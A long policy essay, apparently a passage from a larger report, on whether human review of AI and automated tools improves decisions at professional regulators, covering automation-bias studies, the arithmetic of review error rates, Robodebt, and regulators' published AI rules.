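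A more careful tool might close only the complaints for which its predictions are confident and send the rest to staff. Sargeant and colleagues examine a related design, in which the system withholds uncertain predictions and people decide those cases unaided. They conclude that this moves the problem instead of solving it, because officials may accept the confident predictions without scrutiny. Predictions also tend to be less certain for groups that are rare in the training data, so members of these groups more often go through the slower and less consistent manual process, which may amount to indirect discrimination. The researchers prefer to show officials every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, though they can't yet tell from the evidence whether this leads to better decisions.

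### Who answers for the system

Some financial regulators doubt that requiring a person in each decision is the right approach. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

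The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members, who do not speak for the Bank, expected it to become harder to keep a human in the loop as firms adopt agentic AI, systems that carry out many steps by themselves. The Bank says that by June one of the group's workshops was treating human involvement as one of several features, alongside adversarial testing, accountability and auditable records of decisions.

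The 200 renewals show why the executives' view is attractive. The officer with 18 seconds for each nurse did not buy the tool, set the target or choose how many staff to employ. If the officer approves an unsafe nurse, blaming the officer protects the people who made those choices. A senior manager who must answer for the tool's overall error rate has a reason to measure it. That manager may prevent more harm by finding one faulty rule than a tired reviewer would by glancing at thousands of renewals.

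The argument applies only partly to professional regulators. A bank lends its own money and can generally choose which employee approves a loan, or whether anyone does. A professional regulator can't choose who makes the final decision in a case. If the panel had not decided to suspend the nurse, the suspension would be invalid even if the chief executive accepted full responsibility for it. Accountability also tends to come late, and the nurse may have been out of work for a year before anyone answers for a wrongful suspension.

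The executives' view is much more persuasive for decisions about the whole system, such as whether to use a tool, where to set its threshold and when to switch it off. Nobody reviewing a single file can make those decisions sensibly. But a manager can answer only for mistakes that someone discovers, and if software wrongly closes a complaint nobody has read, the mistake probably won't be discovered unless someone later reads the complaint.

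## Whether human approval catches errors

Most rules that require human approval assume that the person will notice when the tool is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on how people should oversee government algorithms, and compared that assumption with the research then available. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. He thought the policies could also do harm, because a signature makes a faulty tool look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor blame whoever signed. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify in writing why it wants to use a tool, show evidence that the planned review works, and get public approval before putting the tool into use.

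However, few researchers had studied the problem in government offices. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and found surprisingly little discussion of automation bias. Much of the older evidence comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people operate machines.

### Experiments with officials

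Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers after seeing a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

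The experiments measured whether people trust machines more than experts, but a regulator needs to know how often its reviewers catch a mistake. An official who follows a wrong score only as readily as a colleague's wrong advice still lets the error through.

In the experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whoever had made the prediction. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case the effect may fade. A regulator's tool could be equally accurate for every group and still lead to more wrongful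 suspensions of minority nurses, because reviewers would miss more of the errors that fit a stereotype.

Field evidence from the United States is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-protection hotline where a tool scored each report for risk but sometimes displayed the wrong score because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could also compare the score with what the caller had said. A case examiner who sees only the nurse's score and a four-page summary has much less to check the score against.

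Officials can do damage by overturning correct outputs as well as by approving wrong ones. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate.

### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the share of cases that a tool gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *o* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. The final error rate combines the errors they missed with the ones they added:

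final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

Suppose a tool misclassifies 100 of 1,000 complaints, and reviewers check every output. If they correct 40% of the wrong outputs but also overturn 5% of the 900 correct ones, they fix 40 errors and add 45. The regulator ends up with 105 errors, five more than if it had used the tool alone.

Review reduces the number of errors only if c/o is greater than (1 − e)/e. With a tool that errs 10% of the time, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. The threshold rises steeply as the tool improves:

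| Tool's error rate | How many times larger *c* must be than *o* | Share of errors reviewers must catch if *o* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | More than 2.3 | More than 12% |
| 10% | More than 9 | More than 45% |
| 5% | More than 19 | More than 95% |
| 1% | More than 99 | Impossible |

This counts every error equally, which is often wrong. Suppose missing an error does ten times as much harm as wrongly overturning a correct output. In the first example, the 40 corrections then count for 400 and the 45 new errors for 45, so review does far more good than harm. A regulator has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before it can judge whether review is worthwhile.

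A tool's error rate can also affect how many of its errors reviewers catch. Zerilli and colleagues warn that people seem to become less attentive as automation improves. For example, a vendor might halve its tool's error rate from 10% to 5%, but reviewers might relax and catch only 20% of the errors instead of 60%. If they overturn 2% of correct outputs in both cases, the final error rate rises slightly, from 5.8% to 5.9%.

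A regulator can estimate *c* and *o* by mixing closed cases with known answers into its reviewers' work, but it would need many such cases. If reviewers caught 20 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of *c* would be 40%, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 27% and 54%. The break-even point of 45% is in that range, so 50 planted errors would not be enough to show whether review was helping.

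### Studies from 2025 and 2026

One of the best recent results for AI assistance concerns default judgments, which courts can enter when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. Someone should first check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) used a sample of 204 to test an assistant that supported its answers with citations. The assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. These figures imply that accuracy rose from about 88% to about 94%, which means mistakes fell by nearly half. Errors fell by 62% on the balance of the written-off debt and by 48% on the debtor's address.

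Those numbers compare people who had the tool with people who did not, so they show that the tool helped reviewers but not whether reviewers improved on the tool's own accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared people working with a language model to the model alone and found no evidence that the people were more accurate. Participants had some ability to spot errors, since they moved less towards the model's guess when it was wrong. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, far weaker than current models. A stronger model would leave people fewer errors to find, and those would probably be harder to spot.

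AI advice can mislead specialists in their own field. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they changed their minds 67 times about whether the figure was above or below 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, so with the advice they made nine more errors on that question than they had made alone. Time pressure did not make them abandon right answers more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

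The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when that took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. A regulator that makes staff fill in a form only when they disagree with the tool therefore probably lowers *c*.

A clearer display may not make human reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. The researchers designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. This is a good reason to distrust evaluations that measure only how confident users feel, like the Home Office's evaluation of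 its asylum search tool.

The default judgment reviewers probably did better because they were checking specific facts, such as an address, against documents. These checks had clear answers, and reviewers could use the citations to find the relevant passages. The people overseeing agents had to decide what counted as correct, and their standards shifted as they worked. A nurse's case involves both kinds of task. A case examiner can quickly confirm the date of the drug error, but no citation can settle whether the nearly identical boxes excuse it.

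Researchers disagree about how much expertise protects people. Zerilli and colleagues write that automation bias affects experts as much as novices. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that suited their jobs, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no reason to check properly. This seems right but incomplete, because the tumour study used experts on a medical task and still recorded 38 harmful changes of mind. Expertise is therefore at best a partial defence. Accountability also seems to help, according to Zerilli and colleagues, as do warnings about a tool's accuracy, at least in simulated trials with judges.

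Almost all of this research concerns wrong answers that a reviewer can see. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) separates errors that appear in a text, such as an invented citation, from omissions. A summary does not show what it leaves out, so the only way to find an omission is "to redo the work the tool was meant to perform". For the pharmacist's missing email, *c* is close to zero if the panel reads only the four pages. The nurse would notice the omission at once if the regulator sent her the summary.

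Omissions are a risk with case files. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study at a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases. Newer models may do better, but a regulator would have to test them on its own files to find out.

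### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple rules rather than AI, is the best-known example of an agency removing human checks from enforcement. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The Department of Human Services took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as fortnightly earnings. If that figure differed from what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

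Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stopped work and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income while on benefits. Averaging her earnings over the whole year would assign A$500 to every fortnight, so the system would treat her as having hidden A$6,500. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

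Under the robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. People have blamed the scheme for several suicides.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with social security law. The government faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued the scheme for almost three more years. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying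 debts during the scheme's online phase, so debts based on wrong data went out without meaningful review.

Human review would not necessarily have saved the scheme. An officer who checked only the division would have found it correct. To catch the error, the officer needed the student's payslips and the authority to cancel the debt. BTW Media notes that staff were more involved in some versions of the scheme than in others, and that frontline staff, community lawyers, journalists and the ombudsman all warned about it. People found the error, but those with the power to stop the scheme did not act. This supports Green's view that someone must examine a system before an agency uses it, because a reviewer handling one debt at a time can't fix an unlawful rule.

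Removing the staff still mattered because it let the error spread so far. An officer who misunderstood the law might have wronged only the people on one caseload.

### A tool for nursing complaints

The closest study to the nurse's case is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2021), for which Jago, van der Gaag and colleagues worked with the NMC, Ahpra and the Texas Board of Nursing to build a tool for sorting complaints. The tool labelled each complaint high or low risk, gave a probability, and highlighted the words that had influenced the label. It also retrieved three similar past cases and the three most relevant rules.

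The researchers compared the tool with a baseline that simply gives every complaint the commoner label:

| Regulator | Complaints supplied | Baseline accuracy | Tool's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMC, United Kingdom | 1,250 | 62% | 71% |
| Texas Board of Nursing | 3,000 | 69% | 78% |
| Ahpra, Australia | 1,300 | 65% | 65% |

In Australia the tool did no better than the baseline. Ahpra had deleted names and other details without replacing them, which left broken sentences, and it supplied only the text of the allegations. A current language model would probably handle such text much better.

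The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. On the British data, the tool more often labelled low-risk complaints as high risk, which wastes staff time. On the Texan and Australian data, it more often labelled high-risk complaints as low risk, which would be dangerous if a regulator closed complaints labelled low risk without reading them.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the regulators' own past assessments, so if staff had misjudged an old complaint, the tool was counted as correct for repeating their mistake. The study therefore can't show that software assesses risk better than people do, and it doesn't provide a value for *c* or *o*. Twenty-two case managers tried the live tool on four cases each and gave positive feedback on its usefulness, but the article does not report whether they made better decisions with it. At the British error rate of 29%, review would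 be easy to justify, because reviewers who wrongly overturned 5% of correct labels would need to catch only about 12% of the wrong ones.

Ahpra told an Australian senator in *Question on notice no. 5* (2024) that it was not using AI in its regulatory functions. In slides for NCSBN (2024), the researchers still judged such tools feasible but said the work needed repeating with a larger American dataset from several states.

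### The case for more automation

People are a poor standard to hold machines to. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges did not apply a consistent threshold of risk, and they did especially badly with high-risk defendants. A model trained only to predict their decisions did better at reducing crime than they did, presumably because it kept their general approach without the inconsistency from case to case. Benefits applicants interviewed for *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) similarly described caseworkers who interpreted the same policy differently. If two panels would reach different decisions about the nurse on the same evidence, at least one is probably wrong.

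But consistency does little good when the rule is bad, and Robodebt applied a bad rule very consistently. The same review of judges describes a risk tool that had higher false positive rates than the judges and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. A regulator can also use a model to find inconsistency without letting it decide cases. For example, the model can list sanctions that look far out of line with similar cases so that senior staff can investigate why.

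Delay is a strong argument because, while a complaint waits, an unsafe nurse may go on treating patients or a safe one may be unable to work. According to Ahpra's *Annual Report Erratum 2024/25*, open complaints rose 27%, from 4,441 in June 2024 to 5,627 a year later. The growth was in complaints between three months and two years old. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many complaints bodies. If people can produce a complaint in a minute and a regulator's staff must read each one, the queue will keep growing.

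In its defence, Ahpra closed 81.1% of complaints within six months, and its average completion time was the lowest on record. But that average covers only completed cases, so it can improve while difficult ones pile up. A stronger defence is that many of the oldest cases are waiting for police, coroners, employers or witnesses, and decision-making software would not shorten those waits. Two of the nursing study's researchers said in a talk for NCSBN (2024) that up to 70% of complaints need no regulatory action. Helping staff read and sort those faster would relieve much of the pressure without giving software any power over a licence.

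Supporters of automation can also point out that a tool is easier to correct than a panel of people. Retraining one panel member who gives too little weight to confusing packaging doesn't change how the others decide. If a tool makes the same mistake, the regulator can correct the tool once and rerun old cases to find the nurses affected. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, adds that an agency can reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions. This matters for the American government, which reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact.

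All of this assumes that somebody has found the error and wants to fix it. The Australian government could have corrected Robodebt centrally in 2016 but did not. Central control also lets one mistake reach everybody, whereas an eccentric panel harms only the nurses who appear before it. Updating a model may fix one fault but introduce others. Caputo would require a new process for any significant enough change to a model, along with a file documenting each system's purpose, testing and versions.

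Aziz Huq, an American law professor, made the most basic challenge in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which argued against any general right to have a person decide. He considered accuracy, participation, individual reasons and wider social harms as possible justifications for such a right, and rejected them all. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one whose predicted risks match what actually happens. This would appeal to the nurse, who gains little from having a tired panel decide if a program is less likely to end her career wrongly.

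Green accepts that a general right may be unwise but, citing the philosopher Reuben Binns, argues that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context. Huq's proposal works well for forecasts but much less well for these evaluations, because calibration also needs a later event to check the prediction against. A bank can find out whether a borrower repaid, but no later event shows whether the nurse's fitness to practise was "impaired" on the day of her hearing, because that is partly a judgment about what the profession should tolerate. A program could be calibrated to what panels usually decide, but it would then repeat the panels' mistakes.

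Zerilli and colleagues conclude from the evidence on human review that staff should be barred from interfering with a system's output where it performs substantially better than people. The numbers support this rule, provided that someone has measured the difference on the task in question. The nursing study did not measure it for complaints.

### Renewals and contested discipline

Routine renewals come closest to meeting that condition. Suppose a program that applies fixed rules wrongly renews 10 of 10,000 nurses' licences, perhaps because an employer never reported a dismissal. An officer who reviews every renewal catches five of these but wrongly holds up 1% of the others, or about 100. Errors rise from 10 to about 105. The review might still be justified if renewing an unsafe nurse's licence does more than 20 times as much harm as delaying a safe nurse's, which is quite possible.

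An officer with 18 seconds for each renewal is unlikely to catch five errors, particularly when the problem does not appear on the form. If the program renews the straightforward cases by itself, staff can use the time saved to check a random sample against employers' and court records.

Contested disciplinary cases have no established correct answer, so a regulator can't calculate *e* for the final decision. Mistakes in these cases also do far more harm, while a member who wrongly rejects a correct summary usually loses only the time it takes to read the file. Careful review is therefore worthwhile even when it finds few errors. Asking members to form a view before they see the tool's output may help, but the tumour experts did that and still abandoned 38 correct answers.

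A regulator can at least test parts of the work. It could give old files to two groups of experienced panel members, one with the AI summary and one without, and count how many important documents each group mentions in its discussion. If the members with the summary overlook the pharmacist's email more often, the tool is making the panel worse at its job, even if members take care before signing.

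## How professional regulators' rules compare

A regulator that wanted to require such a test would have few published examples to copy. Much of what professional regulators have written about AI is advice to the people they license, and it doesn't cover whether the regulator itself would use AI to process a complaint against them. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) is for doctors who use AI to help with diagnosis or clinical notes. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario (CPSO) covers similar ground in its *Advice to the Profession*. The Bar Standards Board's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* advises barristers in England and Wales, and Vignoles gives further British examples, including one from the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees auditors.

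Ahpra and three other Australian bodies have written publicly about their own use of AI. Professional Services Review examines health practitioners suspected of inappropriate practice under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Tax Practitioners Board (TPB) registers and disciplines tax agents, and the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner regulates lawyers in one state. Australia stands out partly because federal policy requires agencies to publish an up-to-date statement on AI, as listed in the *TPB transparency statement*. A regulator elsewhere may have a stricter rule in an unpublished staff handbook.

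The table compares these four regulators with four others. None of the eight regulates engineers. "Not covered" means the document does not deal with that stage, though the regulator may have unpublished rules for it.

| Regulator | Date | Sorting and investigating cases | Deliberating and writing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional Services Review (Australia, health) | February 2026 | No AI | No AI |
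| Ahpra (Australia, health) | Strategy for 2023–2028 | People decide, "supported by data" | The same principle |
| Tax Practitioners Board (Australia, tax) | June 2025 | AI sorts applications and flags compliance risks | Not covered |
| Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner (Australia, law) | Undated | May use AI for analysis and prediction | Not covered |
| Health and Care Professions Council (UK, health) | December 2025 | AI redacts case files | Not covered |
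| Solicitors Regulation Authority (England and Wales, law) | February 2026 | Exploring AI for complaints | Not covered |
| Medical Council of New Zealand (health) | March 2026 | Not covered | Not covered |
| College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario (Canada, health) | August 2025 | Not covered | Not covered |

The entries for the Health and Care Professions Council and the Solicitors Regulation Authority come from a vendor announcement by Simpson Associates and a news report by Taddia, and they describe the purpose of a tool but not what any rule forbids.

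None of the three Australian transparency statements explains who could approve an exception or promises to tell individuals when a tool has affected their case. Professional Services Review makes its chief information governance and security officer accountable for AI, and the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner's *AI transparency statement* assigns that role to the chief information officer. Neither officer is an obvious choice to decide whether a panel may use a tool on a disputed question of fitness to practise.

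### Do regulators keep AI out of deliberations?

Of these eight regulators, only Professional Services Review has a published rule that prohibits AI in deliberations, despite the common claim that many regulators prohibit this. The rule doesn't mention deliberations, but it applies to everything the agency does under its statute. Ahpra allows only people to make decisions, which would not stop a panel member from first asking a chatbot to test an argument. The other six documents don't address AI in deliberations.

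None of the eight regulators has published a rule that bars public AI tools and does nothing else. Ahpra may have an internal one. It told the Australian Senate in 2024 that it was adding generative AI guidelines, based on federal guidance about public tools, to its IT policy, but it gave no further details.

The claim is much truer of tribunals. Tribunals Ontario's *Practice Direction on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Tribunal Proceedings* and the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's *Practice Direction* both state that members "do not use AI to write decisions or analyze evidence". The ban on analysing evidence goes further than the Canada Industrial Relations Board's rule about rendering decisions, and would probably prohibit the four-page summary of the nurse's file. Including the four mentioned earlier, at least six Canadian tribunals restrict how members use AI in deciding cases.

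Tribunals also give up less by adopting such a rule, because they mostly decide disputes that others have already investigated and argued. A professional regulator keeps a register, sorts complaints and gathers evidence as well, and most of the tempting uses of AI are in that work.

British panels may end up with looser rules. Farquhar adapts the judges' rule on public chatbots and advises panel members always to read the underlying documents, but she thinks generative AI could be a useful secondary tool. If regulators follow her advice, they will have rules on confidentiality and checking, but no ban on AI in deliberations.

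A written policy can also leave a large gap in its definition of AI. HPCC, an American body that certifies hospice and palliative care nurses but does not license them, has a policy on generative AI for its staff, volunteers and vendors, but the policy does not restrict the AI components of common software such as Microsoft Word and Outlook. A volunteer could have an assistant inside Word rewrite a confidential paragraph without breaching the policy, but would have to consult the policy before using ChatGPT for the same task.

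### Professional Services Review rules AI out

Professional Services Review concludes that AI should neither make nor influence its decisions. Experienced medical practitioners make "highly complex and evaluative decisions" at each stage of its scheme, and the law gives them discretion. The agency agrees with the 2004 view of the Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body, that automating discretion risks an improper and invalid exercise of power. It holds to this view while acknowledging that in 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that well-designed automated systems may support discretionary decisions.

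The agency gave a thinner explanation in its February 2025 statement. ANU Cybernetics' *Professional Services Review*, part of a project that tracks changes in Australian agencies' AI statements, preserves that version. It described decision-making as "not open to machine-based inferences or unqualified interpretations", which is closer to an assertion than a reason. The tracker labels some other passages as template language but not the exclusion, so the agency probably wrote that part itself. The 2026 version added the legal argument and the word "influenced". It also expanded the office tasks for which staff may use generative AI, from internal communications to routine tasks.

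The legal argument supports only part of the rule. If software exercised the discretion, the decision could well be invalid for the same reasons as the suspensions of the London dockers. But it doesn't follow that a decision is invalid just because AI influenced it. A practitioner is still using her own judgment if she reads the whole file, reaches a view and then asks a tool which of the doctor's arguments the draft has missed. The better reason for excluding AI's influence is practical. Reviewers often fail to notice what a summary has left out, and an agency that allows no summaries doesn't have to rely on reviewers to catch the omissions.

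Even if an agency bans AI completely, AI used elsewhere can affect its work. If Medicare's administrators used a model to find doctors with unusual billing and referred them to Professional Services Review, the agency's practitioners could decide every case unaided, but the model would have determined whose cases they saw. Doctors also increasingly use AI to write clinical notes, so the agency may have to assess AI-written evidence.

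In the longer term, the agency is considering "the use of AI for managing and viewing medical records", which could test the rule more directly. Software that only stores records and opens them on request would leave the ban unchanged, but software that chose which 50 of 1,000 consultations a reviewer should look at would influence the decision as much as any summary. The statement does not distinguish between these uses. Someone may soon have to, because the general manager, as chief AI officer, is responsible for driving AI adoption at an agency that excludes AI from its main work.

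### Ahpra lets data support people

Ahpra's *Data Strategy* states its rule in one sentence: "Regulatory decisions are made by humans, supported by data." Ahpra's *Data strategy public consultation* (2022) had proposed a narrower rule, under which people would continue to make *complex* regulatory decisions, while machine learning might speed up registration, identify risk factors in complaints and pick out the more serious ones.

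Without the word "complex", the final version of the principle covers routine renewals as well as contested suspensions. Read literally, it would stop software from renewing even the simplest licence by itself, although the case for automation is strongest there. Ahpra may not have intended so large a change, since its July 2023 submission to the government still described stakeholders as wanting people involved in complex decisions.

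The word "supported" is more of a problem, because Ahpra's principle doesn't specify what a case examiner must read or how much weight to give the data. The nurse's score of 82 is data, and the examiner who refers her to a panel is human. He would satisfy the principle if he studied the file for a day and treated the score as one small point, and arguably also if he just saw that the score was above 80 and signed.

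The Medical Republic's *AHPRA’s new data strategy leaves us guessing* pointed out that almost three months of consultation and 109 submissions had produced a one-page strategy. The Australian Medical Association had already objected to the draft. Its *Ahpra data strategy will undermine health professionals’ trust in the regulator* opposed using predictive analytics for regulatory purposes, especially where the source data was unclear and might be inaccurate. It also opposed keeping information about old disciplinary action after a practitioner had put things right. The two objections are connected because a risk model would learn from data such as old disciplinary findings.

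Ahpra later told the Senate that the consultation showed general support for advanced analytics within a legal and ethical framework. That may be a fair summary of 109 submissions, but it leaves out the view of the main doctors' association. Ahpra also said it had not yet done detailed work on the benefits and risks of AI and had reprimanded no staff for misusing it.

Complaints to Ahpra have since risen, reaching 13,327 in 2024/25, about 19% more than the year before, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. *AHPRA gears up for more notifications* (Attwooll, 2026) reported that Ahpra expects a further rise in complaints under its strategy to 2031. The Medical Republic's *AHPRA vows to stamp out ‘unacceptable consequences’ of regulation* found little in that strategy about Ahpra's own use of AI except a commitment to "scan online environments" with it.

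Unlike sorting complaints, scanning can start a case where nobody has complained. If a program searched clinics' websites for misleading claims and passed the results to investigators, people would still make every regulatory decision. But the program would influence who came under investigation, and practitioners who advertise online would attract more attention than equally careless ones who don't. Ahpra's principle does not address how practitioners are selected for investigation.

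### The Tax Practitioners Board already uses AI

The Tax Practitioners Board uses AI to help identify complex registration applications and assign them to the relevant team. It also uses AI models to look for behaviour by registered practitioners that could put the tax system or the profession at risk, and staff then verify the findings. The Board lists "decision making and administrative actions", a category from the federal classification, among its uses. The Victorian lawyers' regulator uses the same classification but does not list that category.

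Assigning an application to a different team can harm applicants even if the Board never refuses them. Suppose the model classes 40% of applicants with overseas qualifications as complex, against 10% of the others, and complex applications take three months longer. All suitable applicants are eventually registered, but many of those who trained abroad lose three months' work. Human verification would not reveal the problem, because each application might really be a little more complicated. The Board would have to compare waiting times between groups.

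The Board's statement gives more detail about testing than most. The Board regularly measures its models' accuracy, error rate, precision and recall, and checks for drift, which is a change in a model's data or performance since it was built. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that the model catches. The invented licensing tool that wrongly flagged 980 suitable applicants had a recall of 90% but a precision of only 15.5%. The Board's statement gives no test results, so a tax agent whom its model flags cannot tell from it whether the model's precision is nearer 15% or 90%.

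The Board says that no AI tool that interacts directly with the public is used "to administer a complete decision". This wording rules out a chatbot that grants registrations, but not a tool that works behind the scenes or one that makes most of a decision and leaves a formality to staff. The Board's promise of human verification closes much of this gap for compliance cases, but the statement contains no similar promise about sorting applications.

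The Board also does not count rule-based systems as AI. This distinction is technically defensible but poor for public accountability, since Robodebt ran on simple rules. If the Board had a program that automatically rejected applications with a missing document, it would not have to mention the program in its AI statement. Professional Services Review avoids this problem by excluding "automated systems including AI". Both agencies are following the same federal AI policy, which evidently gives them considerable discretion.

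### Rules for the people whose cases they are

Rules on what parties may do with AI are easy to confuse with rules for regulators, partly because tribunals often put both in the same document. Tribunals Ontario and the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal each cover their own members' use of AI in one short paragraph of a practice direction written mainly for participants. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal tells litigants that AI can be helpful but is not perfect, and that its own members don't use it to analyse evidence, so its policy could accurately be reported as either allowing or banning AI.

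It makes sense to treat parties differently from decision-makers, because a party is trying to persuade someone else, not making the decision. The main dangers when a party uses AI are false citations, disclosure of other people's secrets and evidence that isn't really the witness's own. The nurse may also have nobody else to ask. Farquhar notes that a chatbot may be an unrepresented person's only source of advice, and that people without representation may find it harder to check what it tells them about the law.

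Several of these rules can affect one person. In Victoria, the most serious cases against nurses go from Ahpra and the nursing board to the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal (VCAT). VCAT's *Practice note* sets out acceptable uses of generative AI in its proceedings and when people should disclose using it. The note would apply to a nurse's submissions, while Ahpra's principle about humans and data would apply to the staff who investigated her.

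It can be unclear which AI rules cover the regulator's own lawyer. At a nurse's disciplinary hearing, the regulator is usually a party, and its lawyer presents the case against her. If that lawyer uses AI to write a closing argument, a rule for panel members does not apply, but a rule for parties should, as should the regulator's staff policy if the lawyer is an employee. A regulator that writes "the parties must disclose AI use" ought to make clear that this includes the regulator. Otherwise the nurse may have to disclose that a chatbot helped with her letter, while the regulator does not disclose that it used AI to assemble the evidence against her.

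A disclosure form won't solve one problem with online hearings. A participant at home may have several devices and AI applications running out of the panel's sight (Kingsley Napley, 2026). Panels often have to judge a nurse's credibility and her insight into what went wrong. If she reads aloud thoughtful answers that a program generates as each question is asked, the panel is partly assessing the program. Using AI beforehand to organise her thoughts seems much less objectionable, since lawyers have always helped clients do that. A sensible rule for parties would treat preparation and live testimony differently.

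People who complain to a regulator are not parties to the case, and AI has made their complaints longer. Kingsley Napley suggests that regulators limit the number of words in a first complaint and ask for more detail later. This would reduce the reading without the regulator using AI. It would work badly for a patient who cannot tell which facts matter and might leave out an important one, such as that two boxes looked nearly identical. The follow-up questions would have to come from someone who had read the complaint.

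### Guidance from above and from one another

In the UK, the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which audits the performance of ten statutory regulators, is the obvious body to make their rules on AI more consistent. According to its *Artificial intelligence and regulation*, the PSA has set up a Regulatory Data and AI Group, where regulators and voluntary registers meet regularly to share what has worked as they consider or adopt AI. They also discuss barriers such as poor data, and ways to find risks before anyone is harmed.

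Most of the Professional Standards Authority's (PSA's) published work so far concerns AI in health care, not AI in regulators' offices. In February it held a workshop with the University of Bristol on regulating AI technologies for patients, members of the public and many of the bodies it oversees. It used the findings in its contribution to a national commission on AI in health care. The commission reported in September, and the PSA promised to study the recommendations in *PSA welcomes National AI Commission report* (2026). According to a report on the PSA's website, guidance for professionals who use AI is limited and scattered among a few disciplines.

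The PSA has said more about regulators' own use of AI when discussing case backlogs, which it calls a clear focus of its plan for 2026 to 2029. It also suggests that AI could show where groups with a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, fare worse in regulatory processes. That would be a good first use, because a model that compares how often employers refer nurses from different groups doesn't decide anyone's case and could reveal skewed complaint records that would bias a risk score.

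None of this is yet a rule for the ten regulators, but the PSA can already find out how they use AI. In its audits, it could ask which AI tools each regulator uses in casework and how it has tested them. When it reviews a panel's decision, it could look for reasons that don't match the evidence, whether or not anyone has disclosed using AI.

The closest thing to an international standard comes from the Council on Licensure, Enforcement and Regulation (CLEAR), an association of regulators. Its members adopted the *CLEAR Principles for Ethical and Effective AI in Professional Regulation* at a conference in Baltimore in 2024. The principles say that AI alone should never make a decision that affects someone's rights, welfare or livelihood, and that a person should review all AI-assisted decisions. They explicitly cover complaint triage, so a tool that automatically closed the lowest-scoring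 complaints would breach them.

CLEAR's principles allow AI in deliberations on disciplinary cases as an input to human judgment, provided that people keep the final authority. CLEAR also wants regulators to keep logs, test their systems and give people a clear way to challenge AI-assisted decisions. These requirements are a reasonable minimum for evaluative cases. For licence approvals, a duty to review everything may be too strict, since a hurried officer checking thousands of accurate renewals can introduce more mistakes than they correct. CLEAR describes the principles as guideposts and "not rigid rules", so regulators can depart from them.

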